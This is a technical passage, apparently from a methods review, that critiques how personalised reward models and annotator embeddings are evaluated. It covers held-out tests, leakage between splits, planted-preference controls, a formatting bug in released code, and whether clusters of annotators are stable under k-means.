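In UMAP plots of all three datasets, the eight followers were clearly separated from the eight contrarians. Real annotators who agreed with the majority more often tended to be nearer the followers and farther from the contrarians. This is good evidence that the embeddings and the map can reveal a real difference. If the followers labelled separate eighths of the texts, no two of them shared a text, so the contrastive term couldn't pull them together directly. The model would then have had to group them through what they shared with other annotators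 or through their effect on its predictions.

But the test was easy, because with two labels a follower and a contrarian are exact opposites, and few real people would differ that much. Each planted annotator also labelled an eighth of the 9,814 offensive-language tweets, or about 1,227, while the real annotators labelled 60 on average. The result doesn't show that a map would separate people who differ moderately and gave 20 labels each. The contrastive term is a further complication, because it trains the embeddings to separate people who disagree, whatever the reason.

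The real annotators at the contrarian end of the map may have little in common except that they often disagree with the majority. Suppose one finds swearing offensive but not political insults, and another is the reverse. If most people disagree with each of them about the tweets they saw, both may end up in the same part of the map. A careless annotator would appear there too, since someone who labels at random disagrees with a clear majority half the time. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate noise from real disagreement.

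A map of preference annotators could have the same main axis, with those who follow the shared direction closely at one end and those who follow it loosely at the other. The annotators at the loose end might have no values in common. A colour gradient also doesn't show that there are two groups, because agreement with the majority can vary continuously.

### A routine for checking a map

Four checks would catch most of these problems:

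1. Start with PCA and report the share of variance on each axis, next to the shares from random or simulated embeddings.
2. Redraw the map with several perplexities and at least ten random starts, as well as one start from the PCA axes. For 21 annotators, perplexities of 3, 5 and 10 would cover most of the useful range. Mark each annotator the same way throughout, and see whether the same people stay together. Colouring the points by number of labels or by prompt topic can also reveal clumps that have nothing to do with taste.
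3. Learn new embeddings from null data, such as simulated annotators who share one reward function, and map them with the same settings. One real map hidden among 19 null maps makes a simple test: a colleague who hasn't seen any of them has only a 1 in 20 chance of picking it out by luck.
4. Look for clusters in the original embeddings, or in the predicted rewards on a common set of pairs, and never in the plotted coordinates. A clustering algorithm that runs on the plotted coordinates will find the gaps that t-SNE has stretched.

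Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) carried out part of this routine on responses rather than annotators in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. They plotted language models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while processing text, for chosen and rejected responses. On both t-SNE and PCA plots, the two clouds mostly overlapped, but their centres were apart. When they shuffled the chosen and rejected labels and redrew the plots, the centres coincided.

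They also tested whether chosen and rejected responses differed outside the plots. The difference was significant on the first PCA axis in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In a separate test in the full space, it was also significant in eight of nine.

Shuffling was enough here because the two groups were known in advance. It recolours the points without moving them, so it tests whether a known grouping matches the layout. Preference groups among annotators aren't known in advance, so the third check needs new embeddings.

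The same shuffle would have been a useful check on one of Galatolo and Beloucif's results. They report that the centres of the chosen and rejected responses are between 2.6 and 3.8 standard deviations apart in the full space, where 0.8 would usually count as large. If the centres were really 2.6 standard deviations apart along one direction, a linear classifier could pick the chosen response from a pair well over 90% of the time, but theirs was right only 58% to 80% of the time. Chance may explain much of the discrepancy. With 1,000 independent coordinates and 250 responses of each kind, the centres of two samples from the same population would typically be about 2.8 standard deviations apart, measured against the spread of a single coordinate.

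## Testing embeddings on held-out labels and planted differences

Embeddings that reflect annotators' tastes should predict held-out labels better than embeddings that have fitted noise, even though both can look equally orderly when plotted.

### Three predictions for every label

To test this, researchers hold back some labels from each annotator and train on the rest. They then predict each held-back label three times, using the annotator's own vector (their complete reward direction, including the shared part), the shared direction alone, and the vector of another annotator picked at random. Comparing the three accuracies is more informative than looking at any one of them alone.

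| Held-out accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three about equal | Any individual signal is too weak to matter |
| Own and other's equal, both below shared | The individual terms are mostly noise |
| Own and other's equal, both above shared | The shared direction fitted badly, and a more flexible model helped everyone |
| Own above other's, but not above shared | People may differ, but the vectors are too noisy to be useful |
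| Own above both | The vectors contain individual signal |

Only the pattern in the last row is good evidence that personal vectors have captured personal tastes. A study can't rule out the case in the third row if it compares personalised predictions with a single model but never tries another person's vector.

Even the last row can be misleading when people write their own prompts, as they did in PRISM, because a vector may reflect the topics a person asks about rather than their taste. Taking the other vector from someone who asked about similar topics would help rule this out.

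But differences in how careful annotators are can't produce the result in the last row. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward. A careless annotator with ordinary taste has a shorter vector that points the same way as a careful one's, so the same response gets the higher reward.

However, accuracy is insensitive to differences between annotators. An individual term improves accuracy only where it reverses the shared prediction, which happens mostly on pairs where the annotator is nearly indifferent. If an annotator's reward gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, even a perfect model of that person would predict only 67.5% of the labels. If the individual part of the gap varies half as much as the shared part, the shared direction alone still predicts 65.4%. If it varies a quarter as much, perfect knowledge of the person's taste adds only about 0.6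 percentage points. Real but moderate differences would therefore produce only small gains, which are hard to distinguish from no gain.

### Why the split has to follow prompts

An annotator who picks the best of four responses produces three preference pairs with the same winner. If a random split puts two of those pairs in the training set and one in the test set, a flexible model can get the test pair right by memorising the winner.

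This would work even for an annotator who picked the winner at random, and it would favour that annotator's own vector, because no one else's vector has been fitted to that random choice. A careless split can therefore produce the result in the last row of the table from random labels.

The image dataset Pick-a-Pic shows how much leakage can matter. Chen and colleagues found that 10,587 of the 18,391 test pairs in version 2 overlapped with the training and validation data from version 1, which the dataset's creators had used to develop a reward model called PickScore. PickScore was right on 74.2% of the overlapping pairs and 68.0% of the others. CLIP-H, an image model without that training, scored 58.6% on the overlapping pairs and 62.6% on the rest, so the overlapping pairs weren't easier.

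The remedy is to hold out whole prompts, with every response to them, or whole conversations. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole conversation turns in Community Alignment and whole prompts in their simulated data. Splitting by turn can still put one turn of a conversation in the training set and another in the test set. That leak would tend to favor the individual terms, so it can't explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from those terms.

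### The null result on Community Alignment

Reward Basis Decomposition uses the same reward formula as LoRe, $e(x,y)^\top V w_u$, but writes each annotator's weights as $w_u=\bar w+\delta_u$, where $\bar w$ is the same for all annotators and $\delta_u$ is specific to annotator $u$.

With $\Delta$ for the difference between the text representations of the chosen and rejected responses, $|\mathcal D|$ for the number of pairs and $N$ for the number of annotators, training minimises

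$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{u}\sum_{\Delta\in\mathcal D_u}\log\sigma\big(\Delta^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u)\big)+\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_\delta}{N}\sum_u\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2$$

The two penalties let the researchers shrink the individual terms without shrinking the shared direction. The weights can be negative, unlike LoRe's. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero after training leaves only the shared direction, and the change in held-out accuracy measures how much the individual terms contributed.

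The text representations came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an existing reward model whose parameters stayed fixed. For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues used 200 annotators who each had at least 50 usable English pairs, with a median of 225. They set aside 20% of turns for choosing the settings and another 20% for testing, and repeated the fits with five random seeds and between one and 20 basis rewards.

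The model's accuracy was 3.0 ± 0.4 percentage points higher than the existing reward model's 64.0%, and all of that gain came from the shared direction. The individual terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, or about six labels in a test set of 9,010 pairs. The paper's descriptions of this change conflict on its sign, but the change is so small that the sign hardly matters.

The individual terms' contribution stayed within noise at every value of the penalty $\lambda_\delta$ from 0 to 16, so the result probably wasn't caused by the high tuned value of 10 shrinking those terms. With no penalty, the contribution was −0.12 ± 0.24 points. Restricting the comparison to the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250, showed no benefit either.

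The unpenalised terms did no harm, which is slightly odd because eight free weights per person should fit some noise. Training stopped once the validation loss levelled off, which may have kept the weights small. If so, the sweep's evidence that unpenalised terms are harmless is weaker than it looks.

LoRe fit noise when the team ran it on the same data without its optional penalty. Its accuracy was 99.5% on the training pairs and 61% on new ones, compared with 72.5% and 67% for Reward Basis Decomposition.

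In the tuning runs, changing only the random start moved validation accuracy by about 3 points in either direction, while neighbouring penalty settings differed by about 0.1. The researchers therefore started every configuration from the same point. The gain of 0.6 to 1.1 points that Shashidhar and colleagues got from grouping TL;DR annotators would be well within the variation between random starts in these runs.

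Individual terms might still help with new annotators, where the model has to fit only one person at a time. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues fitted $V$ and $\bar w$ on 140 annotators, froze both, and learned only $\delta_u$ for each of the other 60.

| Labels from each new annotator | Shared direction alone | With individual term | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
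| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The shared direction improved on the existing reward model by 2.9 points for people it had never been fitted to, about as much as for the original annotators, as would be expected if it reflects tastes that nearly everyone has. The test of individual terms is less informative because the new terms could only combine directions already in $V$. If the first 140 annotators' individual terms contained nothing useful, those directions may describe anyone's taste poorly.

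The PRISM test used all 1,029 annotators in the training population and 15,754 held-out pairs, with a median of 15 pairs per annotator. An annotator's own vector did no better on these pairs than another annotator's. The paper reports a difference of about 0.00, without an error bar. In a related run on almost unaltered PRISM data, personal directions predicted 54.2% of labels correctly and a single global direction predicted 57.3%, which is consistent with the second row of the opening table.

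### Planting differences to see whether the method finds them

A null result means little unless the method can detect differences that exist. Eldagla and colleagues therefore simulated 60 users, each with a known reward direction that gave positive weight to some of ten concepts and negative weight to others. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, one for the high and one for the low end of every concept, and all the users judged responses from this pool.

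The response pairs came from a common pool, and for 37% of them at least one user preferred A and another preferred B, so a single direction shared by all users cannot fit every label. If each user had instead compared a response written for them with some other text, a model could have succeeded with one shared direction that recognised tailored responses.

On prompts kept out of training, the global direction was right 52% of the time in one split, while users' own vectors were right 91% of the time. Replacing a user's vector with another user's lowered accuracy by 33 points on that split, and by 40 points on average over four seeds.

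However, the test was easier than you might expect from its ten concepts. Reward Basis Decomposition still reached 89% with only one basis reward. A single basis reward puts every user's vector on the same line, so most of the planted disagreement was about which direction a user's vector pointed along that line. The labels also contained no mistakes or near-ties, because the researchers discarded pairs on which a user was close to indifferent.

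The vectors also often failed to identify individual users, even when they predicted labels well. In runs that varied how far apart the planted tastes were, only about half of users had a learned direction closer to their own planted direction than to anyone else's. Knowing which side of the main axis someone is on is enough to predict most of their labels, but not to distinguish them from others on that side. This is a reason for caution when comparing individual pairs of annotators by cosine similarity.

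For a more realistic control, the team altered PRISM itself. They chose a direction in the text representations, removed any preference the real labels already showed along it, and added an artificial one, so that half the annotators favoured the direction and half favoured its opposite. Each annotator kept only 15 pairs. The next table shows the results for a random direction, with the strength of the planted signal given as a multiple of the typical distance between two responses' representations.

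| Planted strength | Test accuracy of the fitted model | Personal directions | One global direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| 0.5 | 82.7% | 87.7% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 82.6% | 89.8% | 53.2% |

Directions for confidence and fluency gave nearly the same figures, so 15 labels per person are enough to find a strong, simple division between two groups.

But even the weakest planted signal, with a strength of 0.5, was very strong. If the difference between two responses were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would typically account for 1/64 of its length, and 0.5 is 32 times that. The table has no results between no signal and one that is almost impossible to miss, which is the range where results would be useful. Repeating the experiment at 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, with some labels reversed at random, would show where the method starts to fail.

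### How small a difference PRISM could reveal

The size of the test set roughly limits how small a difference in accuracy can be detected. Suppose the personal and shared vectors make different predictions on a share $d$ of $n$ held-out pairs. If neither is better overall, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 15,754 pairs and different predictions on 10% of them, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points.

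A gain must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being significant at the usual 5% level, so the smallest detectable gain is 0.7 points. It would be 0.5 points if the predictions differed on 5% of pairs and 1.0 if they differed on 20%. These figures hold if the labels are independent, but a correlation of just 0.05 among each person's 15 labels would raise them by about 30%. A fair estimate of the smallest detectable gain is therefore 0.5 to 1.3 points.

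Moderate differences in taste may not produce a gain that large. In the earlier example, annotators' individual reward gaps vary half as much as the shared ones. If their tastes differ along eight known directions, the best possible estimate from 15 training labels per annotator would capture only about 7% of the variance in the individual part. The expected gain would then be 0.1 or 0.2 points, which is far too small for the PRISM test to detect, so its null result is compatible with substantial differences between people.

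Community Alignment is a better test because each person gave more labels. The median annotator had about 135 training pairs, enough to capture about 40% of the same individual variation and gain about 0.8 points. A gain of that size would probably have been detectable against a spread of 0.19. Tastes that vary a quarter as much as the shared part would add only about 0.1 points even with this many labels, and would have gone undetected.

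All of this assumes the method can represent the tastes in question. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they used one underlying reward model and that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist. Their model's individual terms are linear, so those terms miss the preferences of an annotator who likes detailed medical answers but short jokes. A model trained to score general quality may also have discarded some features on which people differ.

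### When punctuation predicts the label

A model can also score well on a held-out test without learning annotators' preferences. Eldagla and colleagues started from the code that Bose and colleagues had released for LoRe and found that it formatted the two responses in each pair differently. It passed the chosen response to the model as ordinary text and the rejected one as a Python list, with square brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the rejected response from the brackets alone.

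Held-out accuracy was about 98% with this fault, but fell to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model, when both responses were formatted alike. The fault had also made all of LoRe's basis rewards converge on the direction that detects the formatting.

Holding out labels didn't expose the problem because the brackets were in the test data too. Swapping in another annotator's vector would have exposed it, because accuracy would have stayed at about 98%, showing that it had nothing to do with the individual. Drawing the labels at random before formatting would also have exposed it, since no model should predict random labels 98% of the time. The figure itself was suspicious, given that labellers in the TL;DR study agreed with each other on only 72% of pairs.

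The code had a separate error in its optional penalty, which was meant to keep the basis close to the existing reward model's scoring direction but used a column from an unrelated internal layer. Eldagla and colleagues corrected both errors before comparing the methods. They report that the LoRe team, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy in accuracy to the preprocessing. High accuracies from the original code are therefore not evidence of individual preferences.

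### Large gains on constructed labels

Chen and colleagues tested PAL, their prototype method, on a version of Reddit TL;DR that Li and colleagues had relabelled by length, so that a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. The large differences PAL found between annotators therefore came from the relabelling, since the experiment did not use the original labellers' choices.

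On these labels, PAL was right 92.8% of the time for users in the training data, compared with 58.9% for a language model trained on everyone's preferences together. A large gap was inevitable because no single ranking can satisfy people who always want opposite things. PAL passed this experiment, which is in effect a planted control.

PAL scored 91.6% for new users, 36 points above the best previous personalised method. But PAL had ten labels from each new user. The older method, from Li and colleagues, treats all new users alike, so it could hardly have done better than a model for the average person.

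PAL's lead over its baseline was much smaller on real choices than on planted differences. On the Pick-a-Pic test pairs that didn't overlap with earlier training data, PAL scored 70.0% and PickScore 68.0%. Chen and colleagues note that PAL could beat earlier results with a single prototype, which leaves no room for personal taste. They suspect that strict instructions to annotators make such datasets uniform. When they added red or blue filters to the images and had one group prefer red and the other blue, PAL reached 95.2% and a single reward model 75.4%.

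PReF's results on PRISM also come from simulated choices. The method requires several people's judgements of the same pair, which PRISM lacks, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o answer as 1,500 PRISM participants, using their survey answers as profiles. They kept 2,262 controversial prompts and collected 50 simulated judgements for each, for a total of about 110,000 labels.

With fewer than ten answers from a new simulated user, PReF's AUC was 10–15% higher than a single reward model's. (AUC is the chance that a model gives A a higher probability of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in one that B won, so guessing scores 50%.) Separate models for each user did badly.

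Several design choices made personal differences larger than they would be among real participants. The researchers selected controversial prompts and had a language model rewrite one response in each pair to suit a particular user. They also told GPT-4o to ignore which response was better in general and consider only the user in the profile. This instruction removes much of the shared preference that dominates real labels.

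The team ran a smaller study with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. It set each person's weights from their first 15 choices. In the next 15 comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

This is good evidence that the volunteers liked the rewritten answers, but not that their preferences differed. If most of them wanted a more confident tone than GPT-4o's default, for example, a single rewrite for everyone might have won just as often. Showing each volunteer a response tailored to another volunteer would have shown whether their preferences differed.

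### Why gains are small on TL;DR

Dong and colleagues ran the same methods on two constructed datasets, P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, and on the real TL;DR labels. P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, while Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as its users. For TL;DR, they used only the labels from the five people who had given the most. The accuracies below are for the largest training sets, and the personalised model is Li and colleagues'.

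| | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 8 reward models | 5 people |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs with at least 30% dissenting | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| How often each user matches the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Accuracy of a single model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Accuracy of separate models per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
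| Accuracy of the personalised model | 86% | 88% | 68% |

A single model can't do much better than guessing on P-SOUPS, because the users' preferences cancel out. In Personal-LLM, the majority's choice predicts most users' choices well, but the eighth user agrees with it only 33% of the time. The single model predicted 35% of that user's choices correctly, compared with 57% for the personalised model and 71% for a separate model. Simulated users are also perfectly consistent, so all their disagreements persist and a model can learn from each one.

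VPL, which infers embeddings from past labels, matched the single model's score to two decimal places for each of the eight Personal-LLM users. One would expect this if its embeddings had stopped carrying information about the user, the failure that Kim and Kim described.

The TL;DR annotators side with the majority on most pairs, which leaves embeddings less room to improve predictions. Much of the remaining disagreement may not be persistent. Dong and colleagues mark these annotators' consistency as unknown because the data contain no repeated labels.

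Five annotators with identical tastes who all judge every pair could produce all three TL;DR disagreement figures by chance. Suppose the summaries in 42% of pairs are so similar that each annotator tosses a coin, and on the rest each picks the better summary 96.5% of the time. At least one annotator would then dissent on 49% of pairs and at least two on 27%, and each would match the majority about 85% of the time. The disagreement figures therefore give no reason to think the real annotators' tastes differed, though they don't rule it out.

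The personalised model's 4-point gain on TL;DR is the most interesting result in the table because it comes from real people with thousands of labels each, but it may not reflect personal taste at all. A perfect predictor of the majority's choice would score 81–87%, and the single model scored only 64%, so the gain could come from better predicting the preferences that the five people share. Separate models for each person, which should capture personal taste most directly, scored 2 points lower than the single model.

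Dong and colleagues give no error bars for these accuracies and didn't try swapping the embeddings among the five annotators, which would be an easy test with so few people. If the personalised model still scored 68% with the wrong person's embedding, the gain would belong in the third row of the opening table.

### A gain from one weight per annotator

The best evidence of a real individual gain comes from a much simpler model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each example with a few features from a larger set, to find 32 ways in which pairs of responses differ. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".

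Using real labels from Community Alignment, they let the effect of each feature vary between annotators:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_{j,a}z_j+\gamma\ell),\qquad \beta_{j,a}\sim N(\beta_j,\tau_j^2)$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ response A has than response B, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\beta_{j,a}$ is annotator $a$'s weight on the feature. The standard deviation $\tau_j$, which measures how much annotators differ, was 0.42 for paragraphs versus bulleted lists and at most 0.22 for any other feature.

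Most annotators preferred lists, but the model estimates that 18% preferred paragraphs. Those 18% aren't necessarily a distinct group, because the model assumes that annotators' weights follow a bell curve and the 18% are the part of the curve on one side of zero. The model would produce such a share whether or not there was a gap between the annotators who preferred paragraphs and those who preferred lists.

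To test prediction, Movva and colleagues fitted a global model to the half of annotators who had given the fewest labels. For each of the other annotators, they started from the global weight on paragraphs versus lists, adjusted it using one to 16 of that person's conversations, and predicted the person's choices in the rest. The gain in AUC grew with the number of conversations and reached 1.1% at 16. The confidence intervals, which account for which annotators were chosen, excluded zero.

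This design avoids most of the problems above, because the labels came from people, the data were split by conversation, and a single weight with a sensible starting value can fit little noise. However, the global model came from different annotators. If frequent labellers tend to like lists more or less than infrequent ones, adjusting the weight would help even if all the frequent labellers were alike. Predicting each frequent labeller's choices with another's weight would test for this.

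A 1.1-point rise in AUC from around 70% corresponds to roughly 0.8 points of accuracy, which seems to conflict with Eldagla and colleagues' null result on the same dataset. However, the two teams used different annotators and text representations, so the figures aren't directly comparable. It is also much easier to estimate one weight on a feature known to divide people than to learn eight directions and everyone's weights on them at once. Adding the paragraphs-versus-lists feature to Reward Basis Decomposition as a fixed direction would show whether the individual signal was already in the data.

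## Whether clusters of annotators are stable

Annotators can differ without forming groups, but a clustering algorithm will divide them into groups either way. Researchers therefore need to know whether the same people are still clustered together when the labels, the annotators or the random start change, and whether clusters from a population without groups would be just as stable.

### Two ways of forming groups

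One can learn an embedding for each annotator and then run k-means on the embeddings. The researcher chooses a number of groups, $K$, and the algorithm starts with $K$ centres, often at randomly chosen annotators. It assigns each annotator to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until no annotator changes group. No step increases the total squared distance between annotators and their centres, but the result can depend on where the centres started. k-means also treats every embedding as equally reliable, whether it is based on four labels or 2,000. Shashidhar and colleagues also learned the embeddings first and then used them to form their two TL;DR groups.

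The other option is to fit the groups and their reward models together. Park and colleagues look for $K$ reward models, with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, that solve

$$\max_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K}\ \sum_i\ \max_{k}\ \sum_j \log P_{\theta_k}(o_{ij})$$

where $o_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s $j$-th label. In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It assigns each annotator to the group whose model gives their labels the highest probability, then refits each model to its members' labels. An annotator with few labels has little influence on the models, and a change of basis makes no difference because the method compares predictions.

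Neither step can worsen the fit to the training labels, because an annotator changes group only if another model fits their labels better, and refitting a model can only improve its fit to its current members. Adding a group can't worsen the best possible fit, since the new group could copy an existing model. The training fit therefore improves even if the annotators don't form real groups.

Suppose each annotator makes 20 choices between a long and a short response by tossing a coin. The algorithm puts those who chose "long" more often in one group and the rest in another. The two group models then match about 59% of the training labels, but they would match only 50% of new ones. A fair test assigns annotators to groups using only one set of prompts, then measures the group models' accuracy on another.

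Park and colleagues' theorem about this method limits how much worse the group models can be than ideal individual ones, but it doesn't show that the method finds real groups. The limit includes a term for how much annotators in the same group differ. The theorem assumes that annotators' tastes vary in every direction the model can represent. Two tight groups in an eight-dimensional model would violate that assumption, because their tastes would vary along only one or two directions.

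### Grouping simulated users with few labels

Fitting groups and models together should help most when each person gives few labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, tested a method of this kind, called PREC, on four simulated robots that walk, run or hop. They scripted 30 users, who each marked 50 short clips of movement as good or bad. Each user weighted three qualities, such as stable posture and keeping to a target speed, with weights that summed to 1.

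PREC first trains a network to represent the robot's movements without using labels. It then alternates between assigning users to groups and refitting each group's reward model. Each user outside a group still counts towards its model, with a weight of 0.05. This mostly affects small groups. In a group of three, the 27 outsiders supply 31% of the total weight, compared with 5% in a group of 15. Kim and colleagues prove that no step makes their training objective worse, but the proof holds whether or not users form groups.

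The researchers compared methods by silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1. If $a$ is a user's average distance from others in the same group and $b$ is the average distance from the nearest other group, the user's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. They calculated distances using each user's true weights, which the researchers had set themselves.

| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
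| Random groups of equal size | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Separate model for each user, then grouping by correlation of scores | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| k-means on the clips each user liked and disliked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| k-means on the average difference in true qualities between liked and disliked clips | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| k-means on each user's fitted weights for the true qualities | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
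| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With two groups, PREC was barely better than k-means run on the true qualities, and on one robot it was slightly worse. With five, it was much better, even though it didn't know which qualities mattered. Kim and colleagues attribute this to pooling labels from similar users. Another possible reason is that some of the simulated populations had only two or three groups. k-means has to split these to make five, while PREC can leave some of its groups nearly empty. The average scores are consistent with either explanation.

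These scores aren't evidence of gaps between groups. Some of the populations had no gaps, because the researchers had spread the users at random. If people were spread evenly along a line and split in half, the silhouette score would be about 0.63, almost the same as PREC's score for two groups.

Grouping can still be useful when the boundaries are arbitrary, because it reduces noise when labels are scarce. On the hopping robot, PREC served users much better than either a single model or separate models when each user gave 10 to 50 labels. With 500 labels each, separate models gave the highest average satisfaction. All these users were scripted, and Kim and colleagues leave real human preferences to future work.

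### Measuring how far two groupings agree

Group numbers are arbitrary, so group 1 in one run may be group 2 in the next. The adjusted Rand index avoids this problem by counting pairs of annotators. Let $A$ be the number of pairs who share a group in the first run, $B$ the number in the second, and $S$ the number who share a group in both. If a researcher shuffled the memberships but kept the group sizes, $S$ would average $E=AB/\binom{n}{2}$ for $n$ annotators. The index is

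$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(A+B)-E}$$

It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

Suppose one run puts annotators 1 to 4 in one group and 5 to 8 in the other, and a second run swaps annotators 4 and 5. In each run, 12 of the 28 pairs of annotators share a group, and six pairs do so in both runs. The number expected by chance is 12 × 12 / 28 = 5.14, so the adjusted Rand index is (6 − 5.14)/(12 − 5.14) = 0.13.

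That is low, even though six of the eight annotators stayed in the same group, because two random splits of eight people into groups of four would match at least this well 49% of the time. Reporting only that 75% of annotators kept their group would hide this.

### What each stability test changes

In *Clustering stability* (2010), von Luxburg reviews ways of repeating a clustering on altered data. Changing the data too much can destroy real groups, while changing it too little makes any grouping look stable. When clustering annotators, researchers can vary the random start, the training split, the labels each person gave, or the set of people included.

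Changing only the random starting point tests the optimisation. If the clusters change, either training hasn't finished or several clusterings fit about equally well. Even if the clusters stay the same, they may still be noise, because every run uses the same labels and can fit the same chance patterns in them.

A new train/test split leaves most of the training data unchanged. If each training set has 80% of the labels, any two of them share 80% of their labels on average. Bootstrapping also varies the labels. For each annotator, the researcher draws as many labels as that person gave, with replacement, so some labels appear more than once and others not at all. This also reuses much of the original noise.

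A stricter test splits each annotator's prompts into two non-overlapping halves, learns the embeddings and groups separately from each half, and compares the group memberships. The next table shows why this matters, using a hypothetical case in which annotators choose by coin toss, the model learns one weight per person on a fixed feature, and the researcher groups people by the sign of their weight.

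| What differs between two runs | Annotators who stay in the same group | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random start, with fully converged training | 100% | 1.00 |
| Random training sets, each with 80% of the labels | 80% | 0.35 |
| Bootstrap samples of each annotator's labels | 67% | 0.11 |
| Separate halves of each annotator's labels | 50% | 0.00 |

Annotators who label at random get a chance-level stability score only when the clusters are compared across separate halves of the labels. But each half has fewer labels, so real groups will also look less stable than they would with all the data.

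Finally, researchers can vary the annotators to test whether the groups depend on who happened to take part. They divide the annotators into two sets, form groups in each, assign everyone to the nearest centre or best-fitting model from each set, and compare the two assignments. This doesn't test whether a particular person's labels are reliable, because both assignments use the same labels.

### Different vectors with the same predictions

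Eldagla and colleagues ran several of these tests on learned reward directions rather than groups, using the 941 Community Alignment annotators who had at least 100 pairs. The table gives the average cosine between repeated fits.

| What changed | Shared direction | Individual directions |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, after 1,500 training steps | 0.82 | Not reported |
| Random start, after 10,000 training steps | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
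| Train/test split | 0.8649 | 0.8649 |
| Annotators, in two halves with no one in common | 0.37 | Not reported |

After 1,500 steps, the cosines between runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.97, as if there were several distinct solutions. Longer training removed the differences but raised held-out accuracy only from 68.0% to 68.1%, so accuracy alone would not have shown that training was unfinished.

The cosine of 0.86 between splits is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because the training sets overlapped by roughly 60% to 80%. Eldagla and colleagues compare it with random directions, whose cosines are close to zero, but directions fitted to pure noise on such overlapping sets would have a cosine of about 0.6 to 0.8. The overlap also explains how the same method could give 0.86 between splits and only 0.37 between halves of the annotators. If each fit is a common signal plus noise that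 shrinks with more data, a cosine of 0.37 between separate halves implies one of about 0.82 to 0.91 between overlapping splits.

Although the two halves' directions had a cosine of 0.37, their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. The first half's direction was right on 67.0% of the second half's pairs, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction.

This can happen because responses vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose one fit gives the weight vector (1, 1.3, 0) and another gives (1, 0, 1.3). Their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 1.69) = 0.37. If the variance between responses is 1 along the first axis and 0.05 along each of the others, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1/(1 + 1.69 × 0.05) = 0.92. The labels only weakly constrain the second and third weights because those weights hardly affect anyone's predicted choices. This is another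 reason to compare predictions rather than vectors.

The individual directions were as stable as the shared one because each consists mostly of the shared direction. Eldagla and colleagues therefore conclude that the individual terms carried no reproducible signal about particular people. A direct test would fit the individual terms to separate halves of each person's labels and compare only those terms.

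Strong groups would probably have been visible. In the team's PRISM test with two planted groups, the learned directions matched the correct group for 98% or 99% of annotators at the weaker of the two planted strengths. With no planted signal, they matched for 47% to 56%, about what guessing would give.

### Stable groups from a single bell curve

Suppose annotators' weights on length follow a single normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no gap divides them into groups. If a researcher splits them at the mean, the average weights of the two halves are $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ and −0.80. The variance between the halves is the square of either average, $2/\pi$, so group membership accounts for 64% of the variance in the weights.

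The split is also highly repeatable. If k-means formed two groups from each of two samples of 1,000 people with perfectly measured weights, the two splits would assign only about 2% of annotators differently, for an adjusted Rand index of about 0.9. Separate reward models for the halves would also predict new labels better than a single model. Both results would suggest two distinct groups, even though the distribution of weights does not show them.

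Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2006 and 2007. As von Luxburg explains, they considered an ideal version of k-means that always finds the best grouping. If a single grouping is best for the chosen number of groups, the result becomes perfectly stable as the number of data points grows, even if the number of groups is wrong. For example, if the data have three clusters, two of them close together, ideal k-means with $K=2$ will merge the same two every time. It is unstable only if several groupings tie for best, usually because the data are symmetrical.

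A perfectly round cloud of annotators would therefore fail the test, because all cuts through the middle are equally good. But a cloud that is longer in one direction has a single best cut, across its length. Annotators' embeddings could easily be stretched this way, for instance if some people follow the shared taste more closely than others.

Von Luxburg argues that the theorem makes stability look less useful than it is, because real k-means can get stuck in different solutions on different runs. With two well-separated bell curves and three centres, it will sometimes split one curve and sometimes the other, which shows that three is too many. This defence depends on the data having separate clusters. On a single one-dimensional bell curve, k-means with two centres has only one solution, so changing the random start won't show that the split is arbitrary.

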